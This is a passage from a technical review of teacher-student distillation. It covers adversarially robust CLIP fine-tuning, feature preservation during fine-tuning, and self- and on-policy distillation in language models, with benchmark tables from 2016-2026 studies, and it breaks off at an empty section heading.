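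Adversarially fine-tuning the proxy on TinyImageNet before distillation raised the student's robust accuracy on that dataset from 31.30% to 51.88%, but lowered it on all nine others in the comparison. The fine-tuned proxy was probably more reliable on attacked images from TinyImageNet and less reliable elsewhere. A student distilled on clean images alone had a robust accuracy of 11.72%, lower than the 17.38% of the CLIP it started from.

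### What a controlled comparison would need

Fu and colleagues also offer a bound on the student's error, but its proof assumes that KL divergence obeys the triangle inequality, which it does not. For two classes, the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.01, 0.99) is 1.61, while going through (0.1, 0.9) gives only 0.51 and 0.14. The argument does work for plain error rates. If the student gets an attacked image wrong, either it disagrees with the teacher's answer or the teacher's answer is wrong:

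$$\Pr[\text{student wrong on }\tilde x]\le\Pr[\text{student's class}\ne\text{teacher's class}]+\Pr[\text{teacher wrong on its input}]$$

Giving the teacher clean images usually lowers its error rate, while giving it attacked images may lower the student's disagreement with it, because the student can match the teacher more easily when both see the same image. The student's error rate is at most the sum of these two rates. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 30% of clean images and 45% of attacked ones, and the student disagrees with the clean targets on 35% of images and with the attacked targets on 15%. The bound is then 65% for clean inputs and 60% for attacked inputs. If the teacher were wrong on more than 50% of attacked images and the other rates stayed the same, clean inputs would have the lower bound. Measured rates would show how much teacher error and disagreement come with each choice,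 but they would not settle which student is better, because the bounds are only upper limits.

A controlled comparison would start several students from the same weights and change nothing but the image that the teacher receives. They would need the same training images, method of attack, matched quantity and distance measure. The researchers would have to tune the learning rate and the weight on the teacher separately for each kind of input, since a setting that suits one could handicap the other. They should also record the teacher's accuracy on the attacked images throughout training and test the students with AutoAttack on datasets they had not seen. None of the CLIP studies discussed here does this. The methods differ in too many ways:

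| Method | Teacher's input | What the student matches | What the attack increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | attacked | class probabilities | loss on the true label |
| FARE | clean | features | distance from the original's clean features |
| TGA-ZSR | clean | attention maps | loss on the true label |
| AdvFLYP with all terms | attacked | outputs and features | loss on the captions |
| Proxy transfer | clean, then attacked | class probabilities | loss on the true label |

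The closest thing to a fair test comes from Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*. They retrained four of the methods on ViT-B/32 with ImageNet images, ten-step PGD and a bound of 4/255. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, on ImageNet and on average over 13 other datasets:

| Method | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: robust | Other datasets: clean | Other datasets: robust |
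|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.8% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 57.0% | 27.4% | 42.6% | 24.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 57.9% | 28.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 52.7% | 19.1% | 47.6% | 23.5% |

The teacher's input does not explain this pattern. FARE and TGA-ZSR both give the teacher clean images, yet their ImageNet results are at opposite ends of the range. TGA-ZSR's results are nearly the same as TeCoA's, and PMG-AFT, which uses attacked images, is close to both TGA-ZSR and TeCoA. FARE stands out because it trains without labels and preserves the whole feature vector, which seems to help on unfamiliar datasets and hurt on ImageNet. On the other datasets, robust accuracy differs by at most one point, and Nguyen and colleagues measured it on only 1,000 images per dataset.

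Other comparisons from 2026 partly disagree. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) again reports nearly equal AutoAttack averages, with 38.09% for PMG-AFT, 37.62% for TeCoA and 37.18% for FARE. But in Xing and colleagues' experiments, FARE reached only 20.97%, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT. Yu and colleagues had found a similar gap. Both groups used two-step attacks in training, while Nguyen and colleagues used ten steps. Using so few steps may handicap FARE in particular. At the start of training, its loss and gradient are both zero on an unperturbed image, so the attack depends on its random starting point to find a direction.

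The learning rate can also change the result. *AGFT* (2026) reports that PMG-AFT had a clean accuracy of 59.77% at the lowest learning rate tested and 53.87% at the highest, while its robust accuracy stayed between 40.86% and 42.08%. That difference of almost six points in clean accuracy is as large as many of the differences between methods. The learning rate may also help explain why PMG-AFT improved on TeCoA's clean accuracy by 8.72 points in Wang and colleagues' main results but by only 0.79 in Yu and colleagues' comparison, which used twice the learning rate.

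The case for FARE is stronger when another model uses its features. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trained PMG-AFT and FARE encoders on the same image collection and put them into LLaVA. With clean images, FARE scored higher on all eight measures of captioning and question answering, by 0.2 to 17.3 points. Unlike TeCoA, PMG-AFT also uses a teacher, but it matches class probabilities while FARE matches features, so FARE might have won even if its teacher had seen attacked images.

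Newer work still studies guidance from the frozen original model but has not settled whether to give it clean or attacked images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two forms of guidance by how they limit the drift of image features, with the aim of preserving a wide range of relationships between images and text. That seems more promising than asking only which image to give the teacher, because the choice of image probably interacts with the choice of what the student is trained to match. For instance, an attack may ruin some directions in a feature vector and leave others intact.

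The choice of training images may matter at least as much. In Xing and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with PMG-AFT raised its clean accuracy there from 59.75% to 61.74%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, from 29.71% to 12.32%. The teacher could correct the student only on the training images, which here were attacked versions of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

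Methods that use clean inputs can also have this problem. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. On average, these six did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached to them. The averages do not separate FARE from TeCoA, so FARE may have lost less. But keeping the original CLIP's features on clean ImageNet photographs evidently does not guarantee that the student keeps them on other natural images, where they would have worked better.

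## Keeping a pretrained model's features during ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage what a pretrained model has learned even when nobody attacks the images. A classifier fine-tuned to tell bird species apart, for example, may get worse at recognizing indoor scenes. The original training data are often private or too large to reuse, so many methods again use a frozen copy of the pretrained model as the teacher and run it on data from the new task. These data may be unlike anything the copy was trained on.

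### Recording the old model's outputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, add a new task to an image classifier without using any images from the old one. Their method, LwF, first runs the original network on every new-task image and stores its probabilities for the old classes. It then adds output units for the new classes, with random weights, and trains only those units during a warm-up stage. Finally, all the weights train together on

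$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{\text{new}}(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{\text{old}}(x),\,p_T(x)\big)$$

plus ordinary weight decay. Here $p_T(x)$ is the stored output, and $p_S^{\text{old}}$ and $p_S^{\text{new}}$ are the updated network's predictions for the old and new classes. The second term uses a temperature of 2, and $\lambda$ is usually 1. Since the stored outputs never change, minimizing this term is the same as minimizing the forward KL.

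A network trained on ImageNet knows many kinds of birds, so its stored output for a photograph of a sparrow may well be sensible. For a handwritten digit, none of its classes is right. The table shows accuracy on the old task before and after AlexNet learned a new one. Joint training, the last column, also uses the old images and labels:

| Old task, then new task | Before | Fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
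|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then everyday objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet, then bird species | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Scenes, then bird species | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) always caused less forgetting than fine-tuning, but accuracy on the original task still fell 7.3 points after the network learned digits. Joint training lost almost nothing there, so a single network can do both tasks. LwF's loss must come mostly from running the teacher only on digits, which reveal little about how it classifies photographs. With VGG, a larger network, the loss was greater even when the new task was classifying birds. ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 60.6% with LwF, but only to 68.6% with joint training.

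Li and Hoiem did not check whether the stored outputs were correct. Their evidence for keeping them is the old-task accuracy above and that doing so rarely hurt performance on the new task. LwF beat fine-tuning on the new task in four of seven pairs and trailed by a full point in only one, where the old task was scenes and the new task was birds.

The frozen teacher can also be unreliable because its batch normalization layers still use the mean and variance of the old data, while the student's adjust to the new images. *Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) reports that this mismatch quickly inflates the distillation loss, so training overwrites useful weights to compensate for it. The remedy is to update both networks' statistics on the new data, so the best teacher for the new images is no longer an exact copy of the old model.

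### How fine-tuning distorts features

The warm-up stage made little difference to LwF but a large one to ordinary fine-tuning, where skipping it lowered ImageNet accuracy after training on birds from 50.9% to 42.5%. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why it helps to train the new output layer, or head, first. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head on frozen features.

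Their argument uses a two-layer linear network $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the pretrained features and $v$ is the head. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu=0$ and training never changes $Bu$. Training does change the features along the training inputs, so the same head has to work with both changed and unchanged features.

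Suppose an input has two coordinates, the correct output is $4x_1+4x_2$, and the pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, which only needs to be multiplied by 4. Every training input has $x_2=0$. Linear probing sets the head to 4 and gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning from a head of 0, in very small steps, increases the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ together until their product is 4, with the head at 1.88 and the weight at 2.13. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so for $x=(0,1)$ the network outputs 1.88 instead of 4.

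Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error under shift:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

The important quantities are $\varphi$, which measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, and $\epsilon$, the error in the pretrained features. The others are the number of features $k$, the correct overall weights $w_\star$, the smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ of the shifted data's second-moment matrix, and the largest angle $\theta_{\max}$ between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. When the pretrained features are poor, $\epsilon$ is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is uninformative.

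The remedy is to make $\varphi$ small by linear probing first and fine-tuning everything afterwards, a procedure known as LP-FT. With perfect features, it provably has no error under shift, but in that case linear probing alone would have been enough. The experiments are more persuasive. They cover ten kinds of shift, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings:

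| Method | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Measurements of the features support the theory only in part. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the shifted features will move less, but they moved almost as far. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, so its advantage may come simply from changing the features much less.

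Kumar and colleagues also tested when the old features are worth keeping. With features from a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on shifted animal images, 71% to 66%. It was also more accurate, 92.3% to 82.7%, when the test images closely resembled the CIFAR-10 training images. On satellite photographs from the training region, fine-tuning reached 56.5% and LP-FT 51.8%, perhaps because the pretrained features suited such images poorly. Linear probing is therefore a way to check a teacher that takes little compute. If it does much worse than fine-tuning on the new task, the old features lack something the task needs.

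### Penalizing changes to the features

LP-FT limits feature movement only indirectly. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, penalize it in the loss. With $\Phi$ for the activations of several layers joined into one vector, their method, LDIFS, minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x),y)+\lambda\,\big\|\Phi_S(x)-\Phi_T(x)\big\|_2^2$$

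averaged over the new task's images. The teacher is the original image encoder, usually CLIP's. An older method, L2SP, instead penalizes the squared distance between the new and original weights.

To measure forgetting, they fit a new linear classifier to the features for each of several other datasets, before and after fine-tuning. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average change in points on the other datasets. All three methods start from a head trained by linear probing:

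| New task | No penalty | Penalty on weights | Penalty on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.50% / −8.73 | 96.54% / −2.11 | 96.95% / −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.68% / −6.02 | 99.18% / +1.49 | 99.52% / +2.64 |
| Satellite images | 98.87% / −3.75 | 98.20% / −0.85 | 98.22% / +1.32 |
| Car models | 84.95% / −0.63 | 83.87% / +0.47 | 85.26% / −0.18 |
| ImageNet | 82.12% / −0.87 | 80.78% / −0.10 | 82.21% / +0.35 |

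The column without a penalty shows results for LP-FT, so training the head first does not prevent forgetting of unrelated tasks. The feature penalty gave the best results on the other datasets for eight of ten new tasks. It also helped on images the penalty had never covered. After fine-tuning on satellite images, the features for CIFAR and traffic-sign images had changed less than with any other method, although L2SP had kept the weights closer to their pretrained values.

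The distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how much their outputs differ. Networks with very different weights can have nearly the same outputs, and Li and Hoiem point out that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs. They also found that a weight penalty performed worse than LwF. *TRACER* (2026) reports the same ranking in a toy experiment in which a digit classifier learned a task based on color. The classifier lost 37.9% of its accuracy on the original digits with fine-tuning alone, 13.6% with a weight penalty, and 1.8% with distillation from a fixed copy of itself.

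The gain on handwritten digits seems to contradict LwF's failure on them, but some of it may be real learning about digits, since the other datasets here include house numbers. The measurements also differ, because LwF had to keep an old output layer working, while LDIFS gets a new classifier for each test. The method did much worse when Mukhoti and colleagues matched only the last layer, so matching several layers probably helps too. In a direct comparison, CLIP learned house numbers, CIFAR-10 and satellite scenes in turn, and its accuracy on six other datasets fell by 4.2 points with LwF and rose by 0.1 with LDIFS.

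These results show that keeping the old features lowered new-task accuracy by at most 0.72 points compared with LP-FT, but not that those features were right for the new images. The drop was small partly because they chose $\lambda$ by validation on the new task. They also warn that the penalty can preserve the original model's biases. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) argues that matching features image by image can be too strict, and instead preserves which images are neighbors in feature space. This would let the features themselves change.

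### A language model as its own teacher

In these image methods, the teacher's targets contain nothing about the new task. A language model can supply better ones, because it can use an example in its prompt without any training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, build a method called SDFT on this ability. Teacher and student are versions of the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes an expert's answer $c$ as well as the question $x$. The student writes a response $y$ from the question alone, and training reduces the sum over its tokens of

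$$D\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;p_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. They derive the method with the reverse KL but found that the forward KL worked best in practice. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

The researchers first checked the teacher on the new task. In one test, which required turning a user's request into the correct call to a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42% on its own and 100% as the teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt. To find out whether the teacher was just copying that answer, they read 50 of its chains of reasoning and judged all of them valid. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

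Staying close to the original model is supposed to limit forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets.

The 100% figure covers only responses that the teacher wrote itself, but in training the teacher scores the student's responses, including their mistakes. Its accuracy on those responses is unknown, though the results suggest that its targets were good enough for the 7B model. After learning any one of three skills with SDFT, the model showed no significant drop on a set of six general benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. On questions about natural disasters that happened after the model's training, SDFT reached 89% accuracy and ordinary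 fine-tuning reached 80%. On indirect questions about the same events, SDFT reached 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

The method depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On science questions, SDFT beat fine-tuning by seven points with a 14B model and by four with a 7B model, but did worse than fine-tuning with a 3B model. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for a teacher with a text in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress these by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

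Researchers disagree about how far the teacher should follow the student. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a frozen teacher was stable but less effective than the running average, and using the current student as teacher made training unstable. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found instead that, for a reasoning model, even a slowly updated teacher did worse than a fixed one, because each round of training made both networks more confident and their responses shorter. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) recommends freezing the teacher but replacing it periodically.

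A more serious challenge comes from Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tested SDFT on news from after the models' training and compared it with their own method, GCD. GCD also shows the teacher the correct answer, but it trains on the tokens of that answer instead of on text the student wrote:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | SDFT | GCD |
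|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.50% | 36.75% | 10.25% | 38.00% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.00% | 35.50% | 7.75% | 38.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.25% | 48.25% | 5.75% | 45.75% |

They blame the student's responses, which are mostly wrong at first and give the teacher poor text to score. This does not fully explain why SDFT worked so well on the disaster questions, which the model also could not answer beforehand. For those questions, the teacher was given both the source article and the answer. Strict accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when it was given only the article, and fell further when it was given only the answer. The teacher in the news test probably had too little context. Two of the three models were also small.

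SDFT forgot the least in the news test, but mainly because it had learned so little. GCD preserved general abilities only slightly better than fine-tuning did, and not for every model.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler way to preserve features, a KL penalty that pulls the student toward the original model's predictions when that model hasn't seen the answer. At a weight of 0.1, the 3B model learned the news about as well as with plain fine-tuning, but at 0.3 and above it learned much less. The original model's predictions about events it has never read about are mostly wrong, so a strong pull toward them interferes with learning the new facts. Adding the answer to the teacher's prompt gives much better targets. In the tool-use task, it raised the average probability of the correct token from 0.10 to 0.55 at positions where the teacher was unsure.

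A model trained to stay close to its old version can still learn new facts, however. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), self-distillation reduced the forgetting of known facts from about 10 points to about 3, and the model learned unknown facts just as fast. Matching only the teacher's most likely tokens worked equally well, but matching randomly chosen tokens did not reduce forgetting.

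## Language-model teachers scoring text written by the student

SDFT is one form of on-policy distillation, which can also use a separate, stronger teacher. Training the student on its own text prepares it for what it will write later, but the teacher then has to score text that it would not have written. Several studies from 2026 measured how much this harms the teacher's predictions and tried to limit the damage.

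### Why the student writes the training text

The older approach trains the student on text written by the teacher, so the student only learns to continue good prefixes. When the student generates text in use, it has to continue prefixes it wrote itself. One early mistake can leave it with a prefix unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

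*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics competition problem with three logarithmic equations whose right-hand sides are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An untrained student rewrote them with exponents of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, did not correct the inconsistency, and answered 5 instead of 33. The same student finished the problem correctly when given the first 128 tokens of the teacher's solution.

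For a student's response $y$ to a question $x$, the usual on-policy loss is the reverse KL summed over all positions:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary for one response of 16,000 tokens takes 4.8 gigabytes. Many implementations therefore use only the token that the student actually wrote, with the signal

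$$s_t=\log\frac{p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Training makes the token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the question is how much 3 rows of 4 eggs cost at 2 dollars an egg, and the student has written "3 × 4 =". The table treats all other tokens as one:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Signal $s_t$ | Contribution to reverse KL |
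|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | −0.29 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | 1.20 |
| other | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 | 0.02 |

If the student writes 7, training strongly discourages that token. The average signal over the student's own choices is the negative of the reverse KL, which is −0.93 here. This average is negative wherever the student and teacher differ, even if the student's text is good.

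### Accuracy on student-written prefixes

If the student does write the incorrect 7, the teacher has to score everything that follows it. To test how well the teacher handles such text, researchers usually cut off the student's response partway, let the teacher finish it, and check the final answer.

Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, ran this test in both directions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Working alone, their teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 85.8% of the problems, and their student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it continued from longer student prefixes, while the student's accuracy rose when it continued from longer teacher prefixes.

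Some of this is unavoidable, because a prefix that covers the whole response already contains the answer. The teacher's curve therefore has to end near the student's 73.8%, and the student's curve near 85.8%. The curves are useful for showing how early the teacher loses its advantage.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, report values for two teachers, averaged over five sets of harder competition problems. They also tested both teachers after a training method of their own, SPTA, had adapted them to student-written prefixes:

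| Share of the response written by the student | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 60.99% | 32.76% | 28.91% | 24.82% | 22.36% |
| Qwen3-4B, adapted | 54.39% | 50.46% | 49.88% | 48.56% | 47.68% |
| Its student alone | 12.49% | 12.49% | 12.49% | 12.49% | 12.49% |
| DeepSeek 7B, original | 46.63% | 40.32% | 37.08% | 37.73% | 36.51% |
| DeepSeek 7B, adapted | 49.14% | 44.80% | 43.36% | 44.34% | 43.83% |
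| Its student alone | 29.58% | 29.58% | 29.58% | 29.58% | 29.58% |

The students' rows are constant because a student continuing its own prefix is writing an ordinary response. Qwen3-4B's lead over its student shrank from 48.5 points to 9.9, and almost three quarters of that drop came within the first quarter of the response. But both teachers stayed ahead of their students at every length, so the students could still learn from them.

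The adapted and original teachers received the same prefixes. After the longest prefixes, the adapted Qwen3-4B solved more than twice as many problems as the original, which means that many of the original's failures were avoidable. Better general skill does not explain the difference, because adaptation made Qwen3-4B worse at solving problems from the beginning. This is the best evidence here that an ordinary teacher handles student-written text badly.

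The experiment doesn't show whether the teacher's accuracy fell because the student's text contained errors or because it was written in an unfamiliar way. Qwen3-4B's student was a base model that had not had the same later training as its teacher, so its text was usually wrong and probably also unlike the teacher's. The DeepSeek student was more accurate, and its teacher's accuracy fell less. The experiment also didn't include prefixes written by the teacher itself, so prefix length alone may have contributed to the drop.

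*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup like SDFT's, with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and separates successful attempts from failed ones. As the prefix got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on failed attempts but held steady or rose on successful ones.

Any model would probably be less accurate on complete failed attempts than on successful ones, because the failed attempts contain wrong answers and the successful ones contain right answers. But this teacher had the right answer in its prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the fall in accuracy. The student's text seems to have outweighed the reference solution, much as student-made attacks can mislead an image teacher that classifies the clean image correctly.

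### Final answers and next-token targets

Falling accuracy does not prove that the teacher's next-token targets are wrong, because an error in the prefix makes success less likely no matter who continues it. In the egg example, suppose the student writes that there are 7 eggs and continues with "7 × 2 =". A teacher that predicts 14 has the arithmetic right, though the final answer will be wrong. Predicting a token that starts a correction, such as "Wait", might be more useful. Conversely, a teacher that recovers several sentences later may still give a poor target right after the mistake.

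A more direct test would add the teacher's preferred token and the student's to separate copies of the same prefix, then have a strong third model complete each copy many times. If the teacher's token led to the right answer more often, it would be a useful target even after an error, because both copies would contain the same error.

The measurements above also cover only the teacher's outputs, so they don't show whether its hidden layers still carry information about an error that its predictions don't reflect. Hinton and colleagues' student, whose final layer suppressed the digit 3, shows that this can happen in an image classifier. To test for it in a language model, one could train a simple classifier on the teacher's activations to detect whether the prefix contains a mistake. If the classifier detected mistakes that the teacher's completions didn't reflect, the hidden features would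 be more informative than the soft labels.

### Five remedies

The remedies change which tokens the student trains on, which model writes the prefix, or the teacher itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues train on early tokens, as do Zu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues stop early only on failed attempts. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) discards attempts on which the teacher's signal conflicts with the final result. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from teacher-written prefixes, and SPTA adapts the teacher.

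The table shows the student's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for one pair of models from each study:

| Method | Remedy | Standard on-policy distillation | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix scheduling | train on early tokens, then gradually more | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| O2PD | train on the first 20% with a new loss | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| OG-OPSD | stop after 100 tokens on failed attempts | 62.6% | 64.9% |
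| ReOPD | start from teacher-written prefixes | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| SPTA | adapt the teacher | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| RA-OPD | discard conflicting attempts | 44.3% | 49.4% |

Prefix scheduling aims to save computation, not to raise accuracy. The results in the rows come from different models and benchmarks, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains.

### Training on early tokens

Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that the loss is concentrated in the first part of a response. They therefore stopped the student after a fixed number of tokens and trained only on those. With an 8B base model as the student, a limit of 2,048 tokens gave 39.2% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 44.2% for full responses. A version whose limit starts at one token and rises by 256 at each training step reached 44.0% with about 42% of the computation.

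Training on only short prefixes can harm a small student. Training a 1.7B model on only the first 256 tokens raised its MATH500 score from 20.1% to 50.0%, but lowered its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 11.2% to 1.0%. In a related run with 1,024 tokens, its loss on later tokens rose.

The experiments also show that late tokens are useful. The 8B student scored 5.2% on AIME24 before training. After 30 steps, it scored 34.8% when trained on only the first 1,024 tokens and 23.8% when trained on only the last 1,024. Training on all tokens gave 40.0%. Training on late tokens alone would probably help less if most of their targets were wrong. However, some of the gain may come from the teacher's general way of writing, which the student could learn even from partly wrong targets.

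Zu and colleagues found, in contrast, that training on the first 20% of each response worked better than training on all of it, and that training on the last 20% worked worse than either. They attribute this to the teacher's targets being more reliable early in the response. But they also found that the teacher and student disagree most at the start, so the student has more to learn there. That could explain the result even if the teacher were equally reliable throughout.

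The two studies may disagree because the base models still had to learn how to write long solutions, while Zu and colleagues' students already could. Unlike a fixed limit, a limit of one fifth of the response also increases with the response's length.

O2PD also changes the loss. Standard implementations often compare the teacher and student on only the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, after rescaling both distributions to sum to 1 over those tokens. For example, suppose $k=2$ and the teacher gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, while the student gives them 0.06 and 0.03. Both distributions rescale to 2/3 and 1/3, so the loss is zero even though the student gives 91% of its probability to other tokens.

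O2PD adds one entry for all the remaining probability, which is 0.10 for the teacher and 0.91 for the student. The forward KL over these three entries is 1.85. The method uses a divergence close to the forward KL when the two networks share few of their top tokens, and closer to the reverse KL when they share many. Above the median overlap, it compares only the shared tokens and the extra entry. In Zu and colleagues' ablation, the new loss contributed more than the restriction to early tokens.

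### Stopping early on failed attempts

Wang and colleagues use the teacher's entropy to decide where to stop. With $c$ for the reference solution in the teacher's prompt, they compute the average up to position $n$:

$$\bar H_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}H\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<k})\big)$$

This average is about the same for successful and failed attempts at first, but later becomes higher for the failed ones. The cutoff is the last point where the two curves cross, which was 100 tokens for their training data.

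Their method, OG-OPSD, trains on the whole of each successful attempt with the forward KL and on the first 100 tokens of each failed attempt with the reverse KL. If $r$ is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, the forward KL weights the correction to that token by $r-1$ and the reverse KL weights it by $\log r$. For the wrong token 7 in the egg example, $r$ is 0.05 and the weights are −0.95 and −3.00. The reverse KL therefore discourages likely mistakes more strongly, while the forward KL disturbs successful attempts less.

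Stopping early on every attempt or on none gave worse results. OG-OPSD also reduced the harm to other skills. After training on mathematics, the 4B model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 60.3% to 49.2% with standard self-distillation and to 54.1% with OG-OPSD.

However, the entropy rule is weak evidence about reliability. Failed attempts tend to come from harder problems, on which even a good teacher would be less certain. Because the method uses so little of each failed attempt, some of the gain may also come from concentrating on successful ones.

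### Starting from teacher-written prefixes

Liao and colleagues studied models that work in several steps and use tools such as a Python interpreter or Wikipedia search. In their method, ReOPD, the student receives a recorded history of the teacher's earlier steps and writes only the next one, which the teacher scores token by token. The method samples step $t$ with weight $0.6^t$, so the fifth step appears in training about 13% as often as the first. Because no tool has to run during training, generating each training example was at least four times faster.

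They describe the trade-off with a bound. Let $R^*$ be the student's loss against ideal targets on the histories it would reach itself, and $L$ the loss used in training. With equal weight on every step,

$$|R^*-L|\le\mathbb{E}_x\sum_t\Big(2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t,\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)]\Big)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution of histories that the student reaches, $\rho_t$ is the distribution used for training, and TV is the total variation distance between them. $B$ is an upper limit on the loss against ideal targets, and $\epsilon_t(h)$ is the error from using the teacher's target instead of an ideal one. Training on student-written histories makes the TV term zero, while training on teacher-written histories should keep $\epsilon_t$ small. The bound does not show which choice is better, because that depends on the sizes of the two terms.

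With a Qwen3-8B teacher and a 4B student, ReOPD raised accuracy on AIME24 from 28.3% to 36.7%. The teacher scored 28.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two and a half problems, averaged over eight attempts at each.

Liao and colleagues' results don't clearly support their expectation that gains are larger when the teacher is much stronger than the student. For the 4B student, the average gain was 2.1 points with a 4B teacher, 2.7 with an 8B teacher and only 1.4 with a 30B teacher, by far the most accurate of the three teachers. Some of the gain may also come from the emphasis on early steps, which standard on-policy distillation lacked.

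On search tasks, ReOPD and the standard method performed almost identically, at 40.5% and 40.6% with one teacher and 39.0% and 39.1% with another. Liao and colleagues conclude that these teachers stay reliable on the student's own histories. That is plausible, because the student had less room to drift on search tasks, which allowed at most 4 tool calls, than on mathematics tasks, which allowed 16. But they inferred this from the students' scores, which would also be about equal if more reliable targets helped about as much as less relevant histories hurt.

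Another experiment suggests that text unfamiliar to the teacher is a problem, as well as text with errors. Liao and colleagues kept the 8B model as the teacher but took the prefixes from larger or stronger models. The students got worse, although such prefixes should contain fewer mistakes. The teacher was apparently most useful on text like its own. Prefixes from stronger models probably also resembled the student's own text less, so the teacher's targets may not be the only reason the students got worse.

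### Adapting the teacher

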